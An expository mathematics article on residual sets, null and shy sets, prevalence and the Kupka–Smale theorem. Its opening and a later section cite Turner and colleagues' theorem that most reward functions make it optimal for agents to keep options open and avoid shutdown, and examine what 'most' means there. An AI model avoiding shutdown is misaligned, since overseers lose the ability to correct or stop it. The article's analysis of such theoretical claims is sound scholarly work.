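# Residual sets, prevalence and what "most reward functions" means

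## What can "most" mean when there are infinitely many cases?

Mathematicians often want to show that a property is *typical* of an infinite family, meaning that most members have it, although exceptions exist. Most real numbers are irrational, and most continuous curves have no tangent at any point. There are two main ways to make "most" precise. The first comes from topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with nearness and continuity, and defines a property as typical when it holds on a *residual* set. The second resembles probability, and defines a property as typical when a randomly drawn member has zero chance of being an exception. In families too large for an ordinary notion of volume, this second idea takes the form of *prevalent* sets, whose complements are called *shy*. A property can be typical in one sense while its opposite is typical in the other, as sometimes happens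 with dynamical systems, which change over time by a fixed rule.

The word "most" also appears in the theory of artificial agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many model environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and in many cases to avoid shutdown. A reward function assigns the scores that determine what the agent pursues, and there are infinitely many such functions. The meaning of this theorem, or of one about most dynamical systems, therefore depends on how "most" is defined.

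In a finite collection, we can define "most" by counting. If 70 of 100 systems have a property, most of them have it. This doesn't work for infinite collections, because a part can have as many members as the whole. Doubling matches every number between 0 and ½ with exactly one number between 0 and 1, so half the interval has as many points as all of it. We can still make a crude distinction between infinite sets whose members can be put in a list (first member, second member, and so on), which mathematicians call countable, and those whose members can't. Georg Cantor proved that the points of an interval can't be listed. Since the fractions can be, most numbers are irrational in this sense.

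The distinction is too crude for most purposes, though, as the Cantor set shows. This set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after deleting its middle third, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. After n rounds the remaining pieces have total length (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. Yet the Cantor set has as many points as the original interval, so counting points cannot distinguish the two. *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) presents two other senses of "most", both of which class the Cantor set as small.

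### Measure

Lebesgue measure extends the ordinary notions of length, area and volume to very complicated sets. A *null set* on the line is one that can be covered by a sequence of intervals whose total length is as small as we like. The fractions form a null set because they can be arranged in a list. For any small number ε, we can put an interval of length ε/2 around the first fraction, one of length ε/4 around the second, one of length ε/8 around the third, and so on. These intervals cover every fraction, and their lengths add up to ε. If a point is chosen at random from a finite interval, with the probability of landing in any smaller interval inside it proportional to that interval's length, then the point lands in any given null set with probability zero.

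The same halving trick shows that a countable union of null sets is null, because we can cover the first set with intervals of total length ε/2, the second with ε/4, and so on. This makes the notion useful when a theorem requires infinitely many conditions, one for each whole number. If each condition fails only on a null set, then all the conditions hold at once outside a null set. A null set contains no interval, however short, so the points where all the conditions hold come arbitrarily close to every point of the line.

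### Category and Baire's theorem

The topological account, traditionally called "category" (unrelated to category theory), starts from dense sets and open sets and does not use length. A set is *dense* if it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A set is *open* if, around each of its points, all sufficiently close points also belong to the set.

Density alone is a poor standard of typicality because two dense sets may have no point in common, as Berger (2019) notes in *Complexities of Differentiable Dynamical Systems*. The rational numbers are dense and so are the irrationals, so by that standard "rational" and "irrational" would both be typical of real numbers. Requiring the sets to be open as well fixes this, because two open dense sets always overlap, and their overlap is also open and dense. If a property holds on an open dense set, an arbitrarily small change from any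 starting point can reach a case that has the property, and any sufficiently small further change preserves it.

Infinitely many conditions require a looser definition than "open and dense". Removing finitely many rational numbers from the real line leaves an open dense set, but removing all of them leaves the irrationals, which do not form an open set. Mathematicians therefore define a *residual* set as one that contains a countable intersection of open dense sets, and they call a property *generic* if it holds on a residual set. The complement of a residual set is *meagre*, or "of first category". Equivalently, a meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set on the line is nowhere dense if every interval contains a smaller interval with no points of the set.

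The notion of a residual set would be worthless if such a set could be empty. René Baire ruled this out on the line in 1899, and his result holds in every complete space (one where any sequence whose terms bunch ever closer together has a limit inside the space). By *Baire's theorem*, every countable intersection of open dense sets in a complete space is dense. To prove this on the line, let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the open dense sets, and let I be any interval. Because G₁ is open and dense, some closed interval I₁ lies inside both I and G₁. Because G₂ is open and dense, some closed interval I₂ lies inside both I₁ and G₂. Continuing this way gives a nested sequence of closed intervals. Such a sequence always has a point in common, and that point lies in I and in every one of the G's. The intersection therefore contains a point of every interval, so it is dense.

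Completeness guarantees that countably many open dense sets have a point in common. This can fail in a space that is not complete, such as the rational numbers. Removing any one rational number leaves an open dense set, but these sets have no point in common because each number is missing from one of them.

So a property and its opposite can never both be generic in a complete space. A countable intersection of residual sets is also residual, because countably many countable lists can be combined into one countable list. Countably many generic properties therefore hold together generically, just as countably many properties with null exceptions hold together outside a null set. Theorems about dynamical systems rely on this constantly, because they often impose a separate condition on the cycles of each length 1, 2, 3, and so on.

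### A residual set of measure zero

Null sets and meagre sets obey the same rules. A set of either kind cannot contain an interval, and its subsets and shifted copies are of the same kind, as is any countable union of such sets. The two notions agree on familiar sets such as the fractions. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke suspected in *Prevalence* that their colleagues gave such cases too much weight, and they offered an example on the numbers from 0 to 1 where the two notions disagree completely.

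For each whole number n from 1 upward, let

Uₙ = { x in [0,1] : 0 < 2ⁿx (mod 1) < 2⁻ⁿ },

where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part and keeping the fraction. For n = 1 the condition is that doubling x leaves a fraction strictly between 0 and ½, so U₁ consists of the intervals from 0 to ¼ and from ½ to ¾. U₂ consists of four intervals of length 1/16, which begin at 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. In general Uₙ has 2ⁿ pieces, one starting at each multiple of 2⁻ⁿ below 1, and each piece has length 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ. The total length of Uₙ is therefore 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows the pieces spread ever more finely over the interval while their combined length collapses.

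Now let Vₘ be the union of all the Uₙ with n greater than m. It is open, being a union of open intervals. It is dense too: inside any interval, however short, some multiple of 2⁻ⁿ appears once n is large enough, with room to its right for the small piece that starts there. But the length of Vₘ is less than

2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ.

(It is strictly less because the pieces overlap.) For example, V₁₀ has a total length below one thousandth, yet every subinterval contains points of it.

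The set of points that lie in every Vₘ is a countable intersection of open dense sets, so it is residual, and by Baire's theorem it is dense. Its length is below 2⁻ᵐ for every m, so it is null.

These numbers are easier to recognize in binary. A number x lies in Uₙ when its first n binary digits are followed by at least n zeros and, somewhere later, a 1. It belongs to the residual set if this happens for infinitely many n. The number with a 1 in positions 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and 0 everywhere else, is a member. A random number, whose digits behave like tosses of a fair coin, lies in Uₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since these probabilities add up to 1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), a random number lies in one Uₙ on average, and the chance that it lies in infinitely many, as a generic number does, is zero.

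The unit interval can be split into a residual set of length 0 and a meagre set of length 1. "Most" numbers therefore lie in the residual set if the word is defined topologically, but in the meagre set if it is defined by length.

Coin tosses give an example that is harder to dismiss. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of heads converges to one half in almost every infinite sequence of tosses. But in a generic sequence, according to Tel Aviv University's *Measure and category* (2013), the share keeps moving between values arbitrarily close to 0 and values arbitrarily close to 1. Two sequences count as near each other when they agree over a long opening stretch. Any opening of n tosses can be followed by tails all the way to toss n², which brings the share of heads close to 0 when n is large. For every m, the sequences in which this happens for some n greater than m form an open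 dense set. The argument doesn't depend on how improbable such a long run is.

Oxtoby obtains a similar split for the whole line and infers that every set of real numbers is the union of a null set and a meagre set. He sees no paradox in this, since a set can be small in one sense and large in another. He also proves that for any meagre subset of the unit interval, even one of length 1, some continuous stretching and squeezing of the interval that keeps its points in order turns the subset into a null set. Length therefore depends on a choice of scale that nearness alone does not determine, and a mathematician who considers that scale arbitrary has some reason to prefer category. That reason disappears when lengths represent actual probabilities, because a randomly chosen point then has probability zero of falling in a null set, even a residual one.

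### Systems, agents and the spaces they live in

The numbers between 0 and 1 are only a training ground. The families that matter for the theorems have more elaborate members.

A *dynamical system*, in its simplest version, is a rule f that sends each state in a space to a next state. The trajectory of a state x is the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. If the states are numbers and f halves each one, every trajectory approaches 0, so 0 is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay close to. An attractor can also be a cycle or a far more complicated set.

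Since a system is a function, "most systems" refers to a space of functions, and that space needs a distance. For continuous functions on an interval, the usual choice is the largest vertical gap between the two graphs. The space is complete under this distance, so Baire's theorem applies, and Stefan Banach used it in 1931 to show that a generic continuous function has no derivative anywhere. Another choice is the area between the graphs. A spike of height 1 over a base of width 1/n is only 1/(2n) from the zero function by area, but 1 away by largest gap. Oxtoby shows that the space of continuous functions is not complete under the area distance. A claim about generic functions therefore depends on the choice of distance. For smooth systems, mathematicians usually compare derivatives as well as values.

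The agents of Turner and colleagues live in a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the states that may come next. A *reward function* attaches a number to each state. With n states it is a list of n numbers, which makes it a point in n-dimensional space, so sets of reward functions have volumes and neighbourhoods like any other sets of points. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible, with reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. (At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step instead.)

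A minimal example has a starting state and three end states, A, B and C. The agent moves from the start to one end state and stays there forever. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is to go to whichever end state has the highest reward.

### Negligible exceptions and majorities

"Most" in ordinary English usually means more than half. Saying that the exceptions form a null set or a meagre set means something different, and the small MDP shows the difference.

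The claim that A, B and C all have different rewards fails only when at least two of the rewards are exactly equal. The reward functions with such ties form slices of the space with zero volume, and an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can make all three different. So the claim holds for all but a negligible set of reward functions, in either sense of negligible.

The claim that C is not the best of the three is true of a majority of reward functions, but it is neither generic nor true of almost every reward function. Any three different numbers can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. C gets the highest number in two of them, so the claim holds in the other four. Wherever C is best, it remains best after any small enough change to the rewards, so the exceptions fill a solid region of positive volume.

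A generic property need not hold in a majority of cases either: V₁₀ is generic but covers only a thousandth of the interval. If the exceptions form a null set, the property does hold for a majority of cases drawn from any distribution with a probability density.

Majorities also lack the property that made null and meagre sets convenient. An argument can safely combine several "most" claims when each has negligible exceptions, but it may fail when each holds only for a majority. For example, "A is not the best", "B is not the best" and "C is not the best" each hold for two thirds of the ways of assigning three different rewards to end states A, B and C, but all three never hold together, because one of the states must have the highest reward. Turner and colleagues note an instance of this in a footnote. Their results compare the power an agent has in two states at a time, and even if most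 ways of distributing rewards support each comparison separately, most of them need not support the full ranking of three states.

Whether a set contains a majority of cases also depends on how the cases are weighted. A number drawn uniformly from [0,1] has a 70 per cent chance of falling below 0.7, but the larger of two independent draws has only a 49 per cent chance, which is no longer a majority. A null set, by contrast, has probability zero under every distribution with a density.

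Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean a majority. They take a reward function, form all the rearrangements of its numbers among the states (its *orbit*), and compare how many favour each option, counting every rearrangement equally. In another footnote they grant that some rearrangements may be more likely than others to be the goal that somebody actually specifies.

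## What does the Kupka–Smale theorem say about typical systems?

The Kupka–Smale theorem is one of the earliest theorems about most dynamical systems, where "most" means a residual set. It concerns cycles, the trajectories that return to their starting point and then repeat. Ivan Kupka and Stephen Smale each published a proof in 1963. Smale (1963), in *Stable manifolds for differential equations and diffeomorphisms*, began with systems that move in steps and then extended the result to differential equations, while Kupka worked with differential equations directly. In *On an Approximation Theorem of Kupka and Smale*, Peixoto says the two results are equivalent. He had already proved a theorem that covers the two-dimensional case, and he went on to simplify the general proof.

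### Hyperbolic cycles and transverse crossings

The states of the system form a *compact manifold*, which is a closed and bounded space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near each point, such as a circle, a sphere or the surface of a doughnut. The rule f that moves the states is a *diffeomorphism*, meaning that f is smooth and that another smooth rule, its inverse, undoes it. It is of class Cʳ if it and its inverse have r continuous derivatives. Two Cʳ maps are close if their values and their first r derivatives nearly agree everywhere, and Baire's theorem holds for the space of Cʳ diffeomorphisms with this notion of closeness.

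A point p is periodic with period n if it first returns to itself after n steps. Near p, a matrix of derivatives closely approximates the n-step map fⁿ. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. A complex eigenvalue represents a rotation combined with scaling by the eigenvalue's absolute value. The point is *hyperbolic* if no eigenvalue has absolute value exactly one, so that every direction either shrinks or grows.

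The map that sends (x, y) to (x/2, 2y) has a hyperbolic fixed point at the origin, of a kind called a *saddle*. States on the horizontal axis halve their distance to the origin at each step, and states on the vertical axis double it. Any other state approaches the origin roughly along the horizontal axis and then leaves along the vertical one.

The *stable manifold* of a periodic point consists of all states whose trajectories converge to the point's own trajectory, and the *unstable manifold* consists of the states that do so when time runs backwards. In the example they are the two axes. In general they are nearly flat close to the point. Farther away they may bend and fold through the whole space, and the unstable manifold of one point can intersect the stable manifold of another, or of the same point.

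Two such manifolds are *transverse* if, wherever they meet, their directions together span all the directions of the space. On a surface, two curves are transverse when they cross at an angle, but not when they only touch, like a wheel and a road. In three dimensions, two curves are transverse only if they don't meet, because two lines span at most a plane.

The Kupka–Smale theorem can now be stated exactly. For every r ≥ 1, the Cʳ diffeomorphisms of a compact manifold with the following two properties form a residual set:

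- every periodic point is hyperbolic;
- the stable manifold of any periodic point is transverse to the unstable manifold of any periodic point.

For a differential equation, the theorem covers both equilibria and closed orbits. A closed orbit is hyperbolic if, on a small slice across it, the map that sends each state to its next return to the slice has a hyperbolic fixed point. Peixoto notes that on a surface the transversality condition means that no trajectory runs from one saddle to another.

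### A fixed point that a small push removes

A simple example of a non-hyperbolic fixed point is 0 under the map f(x) = x + x², where the slope of f is 1. The graph of f touches the line y = x there without crossing it. States just to the left of 0 move slowly towards it, and states just to the right move slowly away.

Adding a small constant ε to x + x² gives a map whose fixed points satisfy x² = −ε. If ε is 0.01, there is no real solution, so the fixed point vanishes. If ε is −0.01, there are two solutions, 0.1 and −0.1, where the slopes are 1.2 and 0.8. The degenerate point has split into a repelling point and an attracting one, both hyperbolic.

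A small perturbation can't always remove a degenerate fixed point. The graph of x + x³ crosses the diagonal from below at 0, so at least one crossing remains after any small perturbation. Subtracting 0.01x, for example, gives three hyperbolic fixed points, at 0, 0.1 and −0.1. In general, the flatter the contact with the diagonal, the more fixed points a small perturbation can produce.

By contrast, a small push only moves a hyperbolic fixed point. For example, adding ε to the map x/2 moves its fixed point from 0 to 2ε and leaves the slope there at ½.

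### The proof, one period at a time

For each whole number n, let Oₙ be the set of diffeomorphisms whose periodic points of period at most n are all hyperbolic. The main step of the proof is to show that every Oₙ is open and dense.

Oₙ is open because hyperbolic periodic points persist under small changes to the map. Suppose f belongs to Oₙ. Its periodic points of period up to n are hyperbolic and therefore isolated, so the compact space contains only finitely many of them. A small enough change to f moves each one slightly, creates no others of period up to n nearby, and keeps the eigenvalues away from absolute value one. Outside small neighbourhoods of these points, each of the maps f, f², …, fⁿ moves every state by at least some fixed positive distance, so a small enough change can't create a new periodic point of period up to n there either. Every map close enough to f therefore belongs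 to Oₙ.

To prove density, we must show that an arbitrarily small change can bring any f into Oₙ. In one dimension, the pushed map f(x) + ε has a fixed point of slope 1 only if −ε is a value that f(x) − x takes at a point where its derivative is zero. By Sard's theorem, such values form a null set, so we can avoid them with ε as small as we like. The same argument works in higher dimensions, with pushes that fade to zero outside a small region, and finitely many such regions cover the fixed points. A fixed point may still have an eigenvalue of −1, or a complex pair of absolute value one, but a further slight change to the derivatives at the point moves these eigenvalues off the unit circle.

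Longer cycles are harder to handle because changing f near one state can affect fⁿ several times if the trajectory keeps passing through the changed region. Treating the periods in increasing order solves this. A point whose period is exactly n has a small neighbourhood that the cycle enters only once per round, so a change there acts only once. Cycles with shorter periods are already hyperbolic, and going around them several times raises their eigenvalues to a power, which can't bring an absolute value to one. The maps with the property obtained at each stage form an open set, so all later changes can be small enough to preserve that property.

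Peixoto gives a version of this for differential equations. If no closed orbit has a period shorter than τ, he first treats the orbits with periods from τ to 3τ/2, then those up to 2τ, and so on in steps of τ/2. Two turns around any closed orbit take at least 2τ, which is beyond the range of the first step, so he can skip a delicate argument about repeated returns.

The condition on stable and unstable manifolds needs a different argument. These manifolds can be infinitely long, and a tiny change to f may move their distant parts a long way, so the proof uses bounded pieces. It starts with a small disc around the periodic point in each manifold, then carries the unstable disc forward m steps and the stable disc back m steps. For a fixed m, the resulting pieces are compact and vary continuously with f, and as m grows they fill out the whole manifolds.

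If two compact pieces are transverse, they remain so after any small enough change, which gives openness. If they aren't, then by a theorem of René Thom, some arbitrarily small displacement of one piece makes them transverse. Peixoto produces that displacement by altering the system inside a thin tube of trajectories between the two cycles. So near any map in Oₙ, the maps whose pieces of size m are all transverse (for cycles of period up to n) form an open dense set. *The Kupka-Smale Theorem* (Palis and de Melo, 1982) gives the standard textbook proof, which has the same stages.

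Finally, the conditions must hold for every n and every m. There are countably many of them, so the maps that satisfy all of them form a residual set, which is dense by Baire's theorem.

### Why the set is residual and not open

Each Oₙ is open, but the size of the neighbourhood around a given map may shrink towards zero as n grows. Consider the map that rotates a circle by a fraction α of a full turn. If α is irrational, no state ever returns exactly to its starting point, so the map has no periodic points and meets both Kupka–Smale conditions vacuously. If α is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, every state returns after q steps and the q-step map has slope 1 everywhere, so no periodic point is hyperbolic. Fractions come arbitrarily close to every irrational number, so the Kupka–Smale maps of the circle don't form an open set.

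For α = √2 − 1 = 0.41421…, the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 5 is 2/5, about 0.014 away. With denominators up to 12 it is 5/12, about 0.0025 away, and with denominators up to 29 it is 12/29, about 0.0004 away. A neighbourhood of this rotation that stays inside O₂₉ therefore has a radius of at most about 0.0004, and no neighbourhood stays inside Oₙ for every n.

On the circle this matters little, since the Kupka–Smale maps still contain an open dense set, the maps that have periodic points, all of them hyperbolic. In two or more dimensions, they no longer contain an open dense set when r ≥ 2. Kaloshin (1999), in *Generic Diffeomorphisms with Superexponential Growth of Number of Periodic Orbits*, describes open regions of the space of diffeomorphisms in which the maps with a whole curve of periodic points are dense. The points of such a curve are not isolated, so they can't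 be hyperbolic. Every Kupka–Smale map in these regions therefore has maps arbitrarily close to it that violate the first condition. Berger traces the discovery that the condition is not open and dense to Newhouse, in *Diffeomorphisms with infinitely many sinks*. *Overdetermined ODEs and Rigid Periodic States in Network Dynamics* (2021), paraphrasing the theorem for differential equations, describes all the properties in it as "open and dense—indeed, residual". That is correct for hyperbolic equilibria but too strong for the closed orbits.

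### What follows for a typical system

The theorem implies that Kupka–Smale maps exist on every compact manifold and that every map has Kupka–Smale maps arbitrarily close to it. A Kupka–Smale map has only finitely many periodic points of each period, because hyperbolic periodic points of a given period are isolated and the manifold is compact.

Mathematicians mostly use the theorem to justify assuming that a map is Kupka–Smale. Since generic properties can be combined, a proof can also assume that the map has other generic properties. For example, *Homoclinic tangencies and hyperbolicity for surface diffeomorphisms* intersects the Kupka–Smale maps with two other residual sets. For maps in one of these sets, cycles come arbitrarily close to every non-wandering state. A state is non-wandering if the map eventually carries part of any neighbourhood of it back into that neighbourhood. The stages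 of the theorem's proof are also useful separately. *Abundance of C^1-robust homoclinic tangencies* (2009) establishes a result about all cycles by proving it for periods up to n, inside the open dense set Oₙ, and then intersecting over n.

This way of working encourages people to speak of "the generic diffeomorphism", which Guihéneuf (2018), in *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems*, calls a very bad abuse of language. No diffeomorphism has every generic property, because for any diffeomorphism g, the diffeomorphisms different from g form an open dense set. Being different from g is therefore a generic property that g lacks.

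The theorem also implies little about how a typical system behaves overall. Katok and Hasselblatt write that it makes hyperbolic behaviour typical only "in a certain rather weak sense". It restricts the cycles, and some systems, such as irrational rotations, have none. Even if a system has infinitely many cycles, each with eigenvalues off the unit circle, the absolute values of those eigenvalues may approach one as the periods grow.

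The theorem also assigns no probability to the Kupka–Smale maps. The proof shows that each Oₙ contains some neighbourhood of each of its members, but it puts no lower limit on the size of those neighbourhoods. For all the proof shows, the Oₙ could be as sparse as the sets Vₘ of the previous section. Kaloshin accordingly warns that the theorem doesn't imply that "almost every" diffeomorphism is Kupka–Smale. (He cites a separate proof that these maps are also prevalent.)

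The Kupka–Smale theorem doesn't guarantee *structural stability*, an idea that the Scholarpedia article *Structural stability* traces to a 1937 paper by Andronov and Pontrjagin. A map is structurally stable if a continuous change of coordinates can turn it into any map close enough to it. Such a change matches the periodic points of the two maps one to one, period by period. In the regions that Kaloshin describes, we can find two kinds of map arbitrarily close to any given map: a Kupka–Smale map, with finitely many periodic points of each period, and a map with a whole curve of periodic points. The given map can't match both, so no map in these regions is structurally stable.

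### How the choice of distance matters

All of this depends on what counts as a small change. If we compared maps only by their values, we could add a tiny but steep wiggle to x/2 near 0 and make the graph cross the diagonal several times, or run along it for a stretch. The hyperbolic point would then no longer persist in any useful sense, and the openness step would fail. Comparing first derivatives as well rules out the steep wiggle.

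On spaces that are not compact, even comparing derivatives isn't enough. Peixoto considers a differential equation with infinitely many hyperbolic equilibria that go to infinity while their eigenvalues tend to zero. If we judge closeness only on bounded regions, or with the same tolerance everywhere, a very close equation may lack those equilibria. He therefore uses Hassler Whitney's stricter notion of closeness, in which the tolerance may shrink towards infinity, and the theorem holds again.

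The theorem also holds under stricter distances, for every r ≥ 1. *From a differentiable to a real analytic perturbation theory* (Broer and Tangerman, 1986) extends it to real analytic differential equations, those given near each point by convergent power series. The usual local pushes don't work for these equations, because an analytic function that vanishes throughout a region vanishes everywhere. Broer and Tangerman instead blur a local push with the heat equation, which makes it analytic but spreads it thinly over the whole space. Each new push then disturbs the results of the earlier ones, but a small enough disturbance is harmless because the properties secured at each earlier stage hold on an open set.

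The Kupka–Smale theorem can fail when we restrict the family of maps. If a map of a surface preserves area and orientation, the two eigenvalues at a fixed point multiply to 1. If they are a complex pair, both have absolute value 1, and this remains true after small area-preserving changes to the map. Non-hyperbolic points can therefore persist, so the first Kupka–Smale condition is not generic among these maps. In three or more dimensions, the pair's absolute value can move away from 1 because the other eigenvalues can compensate, and a volume-preserving version of the theorem holds. *Nonuniform Hyperbolicity, Global Dominated Splittings and Generic Properties of Volume-Preserving Diffeomorphisms* (2009) uses this version.

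For statements beyond Kupka–Smale, the choice between C¹ and C² can be decisive. A push that moves states by up to 0.00001 and fades out over a distance of 0.001 changes slopes by only roughly 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01, but it changes second derivatives by roughly 0.00001/0.001² = 10. A C¹-small change can redirect a trajectory within a tiny region in a way that no C²-small change can.

Jacob Palis conjectured that every diffeomorphism of a surface can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one of two kinds of map. The first kind is hyperbolic, with uniform contraction and expansion along all its recurrent trajectories. The second kind has a saddle whose stable and unstable manifolds are tangent at some point. Kaloshin reports that the conjecture had been proved for C¹ closeness by 1999, but he still treated it as unproved for Cʳ closeness in general. The C¹ proof doesn't settle the stricter case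 because the approximating map may have very different second derivatives from the original.

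## How does prevalence define "almost every"?

The Kupka–Smale theorem shows that the Kupka–Smale maps form a residual set, but not that a randomly chosen map is Kupka–Smale with probability one. A counterpart of volume on the space of maps would help to show this. No such counterpart exists, so prevalence defines "almost every" without one.

### Why function spaces have no volume

In any finite number of dimensions, Lebesgue measure gives every ball a positive, finite size, and shifting a set doesn't change its size. No measure has both properties on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, where shifting a set means adding a fixed function to all its members.

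The distance between two continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 can be defined as the largest vertical gap between their graphs. The ball of radius 1 around the zero function then contains the functions whose graphs stay strictly between −1 and 1. Let b₁ be a triangular bump of height ½ over the interval from ½ to 1, b₂ a bump of the same height over the interval from ¼ to ½, b₃ one over the interval from ⅛ to ¼, and so on. Where one bump peaks, the others are zero, so any two are exactly ½ apart. The balls of radius ¼ around the bumps therefore don't overlap. They are shifted copies of one another and all fit inside the ball of radius 1.

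Suppose a shift-invariant measure gives the ball of radius 1 a finite size. Infinitely many disjoint balls of radius ¼ fit inside it, and they all have the same size because the measure is shift-invariant, so each has size zero. But countably many balls of radius ¼ cover the whole space. We can centre them on the piecewise linear functions whose corners have rational coordinates, since those functions can be listed and come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. The whole space therefore has size zero. The argument works for a ball of any radius if we make the bumps smaller or larger, so a shift-invariant measure is either zero everywhere or infinite on every non-empty open set. Hunt and colleagues give this argument for every infinite-dimensional Banach space (a complete vector space with a notion of length) that is *separable*, meaning it has a countable dense subset.

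A disc of radius 1 can hold at most 16 disjoint discs of radius ¼, because each has a sixteenth of the larger disc's area. In n dimensions, a ball of radius 1 can hold at most 4ⁿ disjoint balls of radius ¼, and in infinitely many dimensions there is no limit.

A weaker requirement is that a measure's null sets remain null when shifted, even if other sets change size. The normal distribution on the real line meets this requirement, but in the usual infinite-dimensional function spaces, no finite measure does except the zero measure. Wiener measure, for example, is the probability distribution of the path of a particle in Brownian motion. If all paths start at 0, the functions with f(0) = 1 have probability zero. Subtracting 1 from each of them gives the functions with f(0) = 0, which have probability one.

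### Shy sets

Hunt and colleagues looked instead for a description of null sets that doesn't mention volume. Suppose that a set S in the plane meets every horizontal line in a set of length zero. Then S has area zero, because we can compute its area by adding up the lengths of its horizontal slices. The assumption means that a point chosen uniformly from a horizontal segment lands in S with probability zero, wherever we put the segment. A horizontal line fails this test even though it has area zero, because a horizontal segment can lie entirely inside it. The line passes if we use a vertical segment, which meets it in at most one point.

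Let S be a Borel set in n dimensions, meaning a set that we can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Then S is null if and only if there is a probability measure μ with compact support such that μ(S + v) = 0 for every vector v. This means that a random choice from μ has probability zero of landing in S + v, which is S shifted by v. "Compact support" means that μ puts all its probability on a compact set, one in which every sequence has a subsequence converging to a point of the set.

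If S is null, we can take μ to be the uniform distribution on a ball. For the converse, we compute the size of the set of pairs (x, y) with x + y in S in two ways, measuring x by μ and y by volume:

∫ μ(S − y) dy = ∫ vol(S − x) dμ(x) = vol(S).

The left side is zero by assumption, so S has volume zero.

This condition on μ makes sense in a function space too. In 1992 Hunt and colleagues therefore adopted it as a definition, for any vector space with a complete distance in which addition and scaling are continuous:

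- a Borel set S is *shy* if some probability measure μ with compact support satisfies μ(S + v) = 0 for every v in the space;
- every subset of a shy Borel set is also shy;
- a set is *prevalent* if its complement is shy.

They use "almost every" for properties that hold on a prevalent set. The word "shy" was John Milnor's suggestion.

The survey *Prevalence* (Ott and Yorke, 2005) describes μ as a family of perturbations. A property is prevalent if we can fix one distribution of random perturbations such that adding a perturbation to any member of the space gives, with probability one, a member with the property. We must choose the distribution before we know the starting point. Otherwise any property that even one function has would be prevalent, since from any f we could choose the perturbation that leads to that function. The perturbations can be as small as we like, because we can split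 any compact support into finitely many small pieces, at least one of which has positive probability, and use that piece alone.

Jens Christensen had introduced essentially the same notion in 1972 under the name *Haar zero sets*. The name refers to Haar measure, which extends Lebesgue measure to many groups but not to infinite-dimensional function spaces. Christensen used these sets to prove a version of Rademacher's theorem, which concerns the differentiability of functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Elekes and Nagy, in *Haar null and Haar meager sets*, describe the 1992 definition as an independent rediscovery. Hunt and colleagues credited Christensen in an addendum the same year and noted that the two definitions agree in separable spaces.

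### Rules for shy sets

Shy sets follow the same rules as null sets and meagre sets. Subsets and shifted copies of a shy set are shy by definition. No shy set contains a ball. If one did, we could choose a μ with support smaller than the ball and shift the ball to cover that support, so the shifted ball would have probability one, but the definition requires every shifted copy of the set to have probability zero. Prevalent sets are therefore dense.

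The union of two shy sets S and T is also shy. Suppose that, from any starting point, adding a perturbation drawn from μ misses S with probability one, and adding one drawn from ν misses T with probability one. Draw x from μ and y from ν independently, and add both to the starting point f. For any fixed y, f + y is another starting point, so f + x + y misses S with probability one. By the same reasoning with x fixed, f + x + y also misses T with probability one, so it misses the union with probability one.

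For countably many shy sets, we add together independent perturbations, one for each set. We choose the nth to have size at most 2⁻ⁿ so that the sum converges. This step requires the space to be complete, as Baire's theorem does.

Whether a set is shy depends on the surrounding space. Functions with a continuous derivative are dense but shy in the space of continuous functions. Let f be any continuous function and let g(x) = |x − ½|. If f + λg and f + κg both had a continuous derivative for two different numbers λ and κ, their difference would too. But that difference is a non-zero multiple of g, which has a corner at ½. So f + λg has a continuous derivative for at most one λ, and a random λ has probability zero of being that one. We therefore can't infer anything about almost every differentiable function from a theorem about almost every continuous one.

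### Proofs by adding a few functions

The last argument used only multiples of a single function. Hunt and colleagues call a finite-dimensional space of perturbations a *probe* if, from every starting point, the perturbations that fail to give the desired property form a null set in that space. Once we have a probe, we can take μ to be the uniform distribution on a ball inside it.

Their simplest example is that almost every integrable function f on the interval from 0 to 1 has a non-zero integral. Here the probe consists of the constant functions. Adding a constant λ to f raises the integral by exactly λ, so

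∫ (f(x) + λ) dx = 0 only when λ = −∫ f(x) dx.

Each function f has exactly one bad constant, such as −½ for f(x) = x, and a number drawn uniformly from an interval has probability zero of equaling it. Constants have derivatives of every order, so the same proof works for continuous functions and for functions with any number of continuous derivatives.

A similar proof shows the less obvious fact that the series a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … diverges for almost every sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … whose squares have a finite sum. The probe consists of all multiples of the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …, whose sum diverges although the sum of its squares is finite. If adding two different multiples of this sequence to a given sequence gave convergent series, subtracting one series from the other would make 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … converge.

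A probe spanned by one function isn't always enough. For example, almost every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has no derivative anywhere, which is the prevalent counterpart of Banach's result about generic functions. Suppose we try to prove this by adding multiples of a continuous function g. If we start from f(x) = −x g(x), then f(x) + λg(x) = (λ − x) g(x). This function is zero at x = λ, and the line from that point to a nearby point (x, (λ − x) g(x)) has slope −g(x), which approaches −g(λ) as x approaches λ. The function therefore has a derivative at λ for every λ between 0 and 1, so no single g works. Brian Hunt's proof uses a probe spanned by two functions, chosen so that every linear combination of them except zero is nowhere differentiable.

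### Almost every map has only hyperbolic cycles

Hunt and colleagues also proved that almost every C¹ map of n-dimensional space to itself has only hyperbolic periodic points, which is the first of the two Kupka–Smale conditions.

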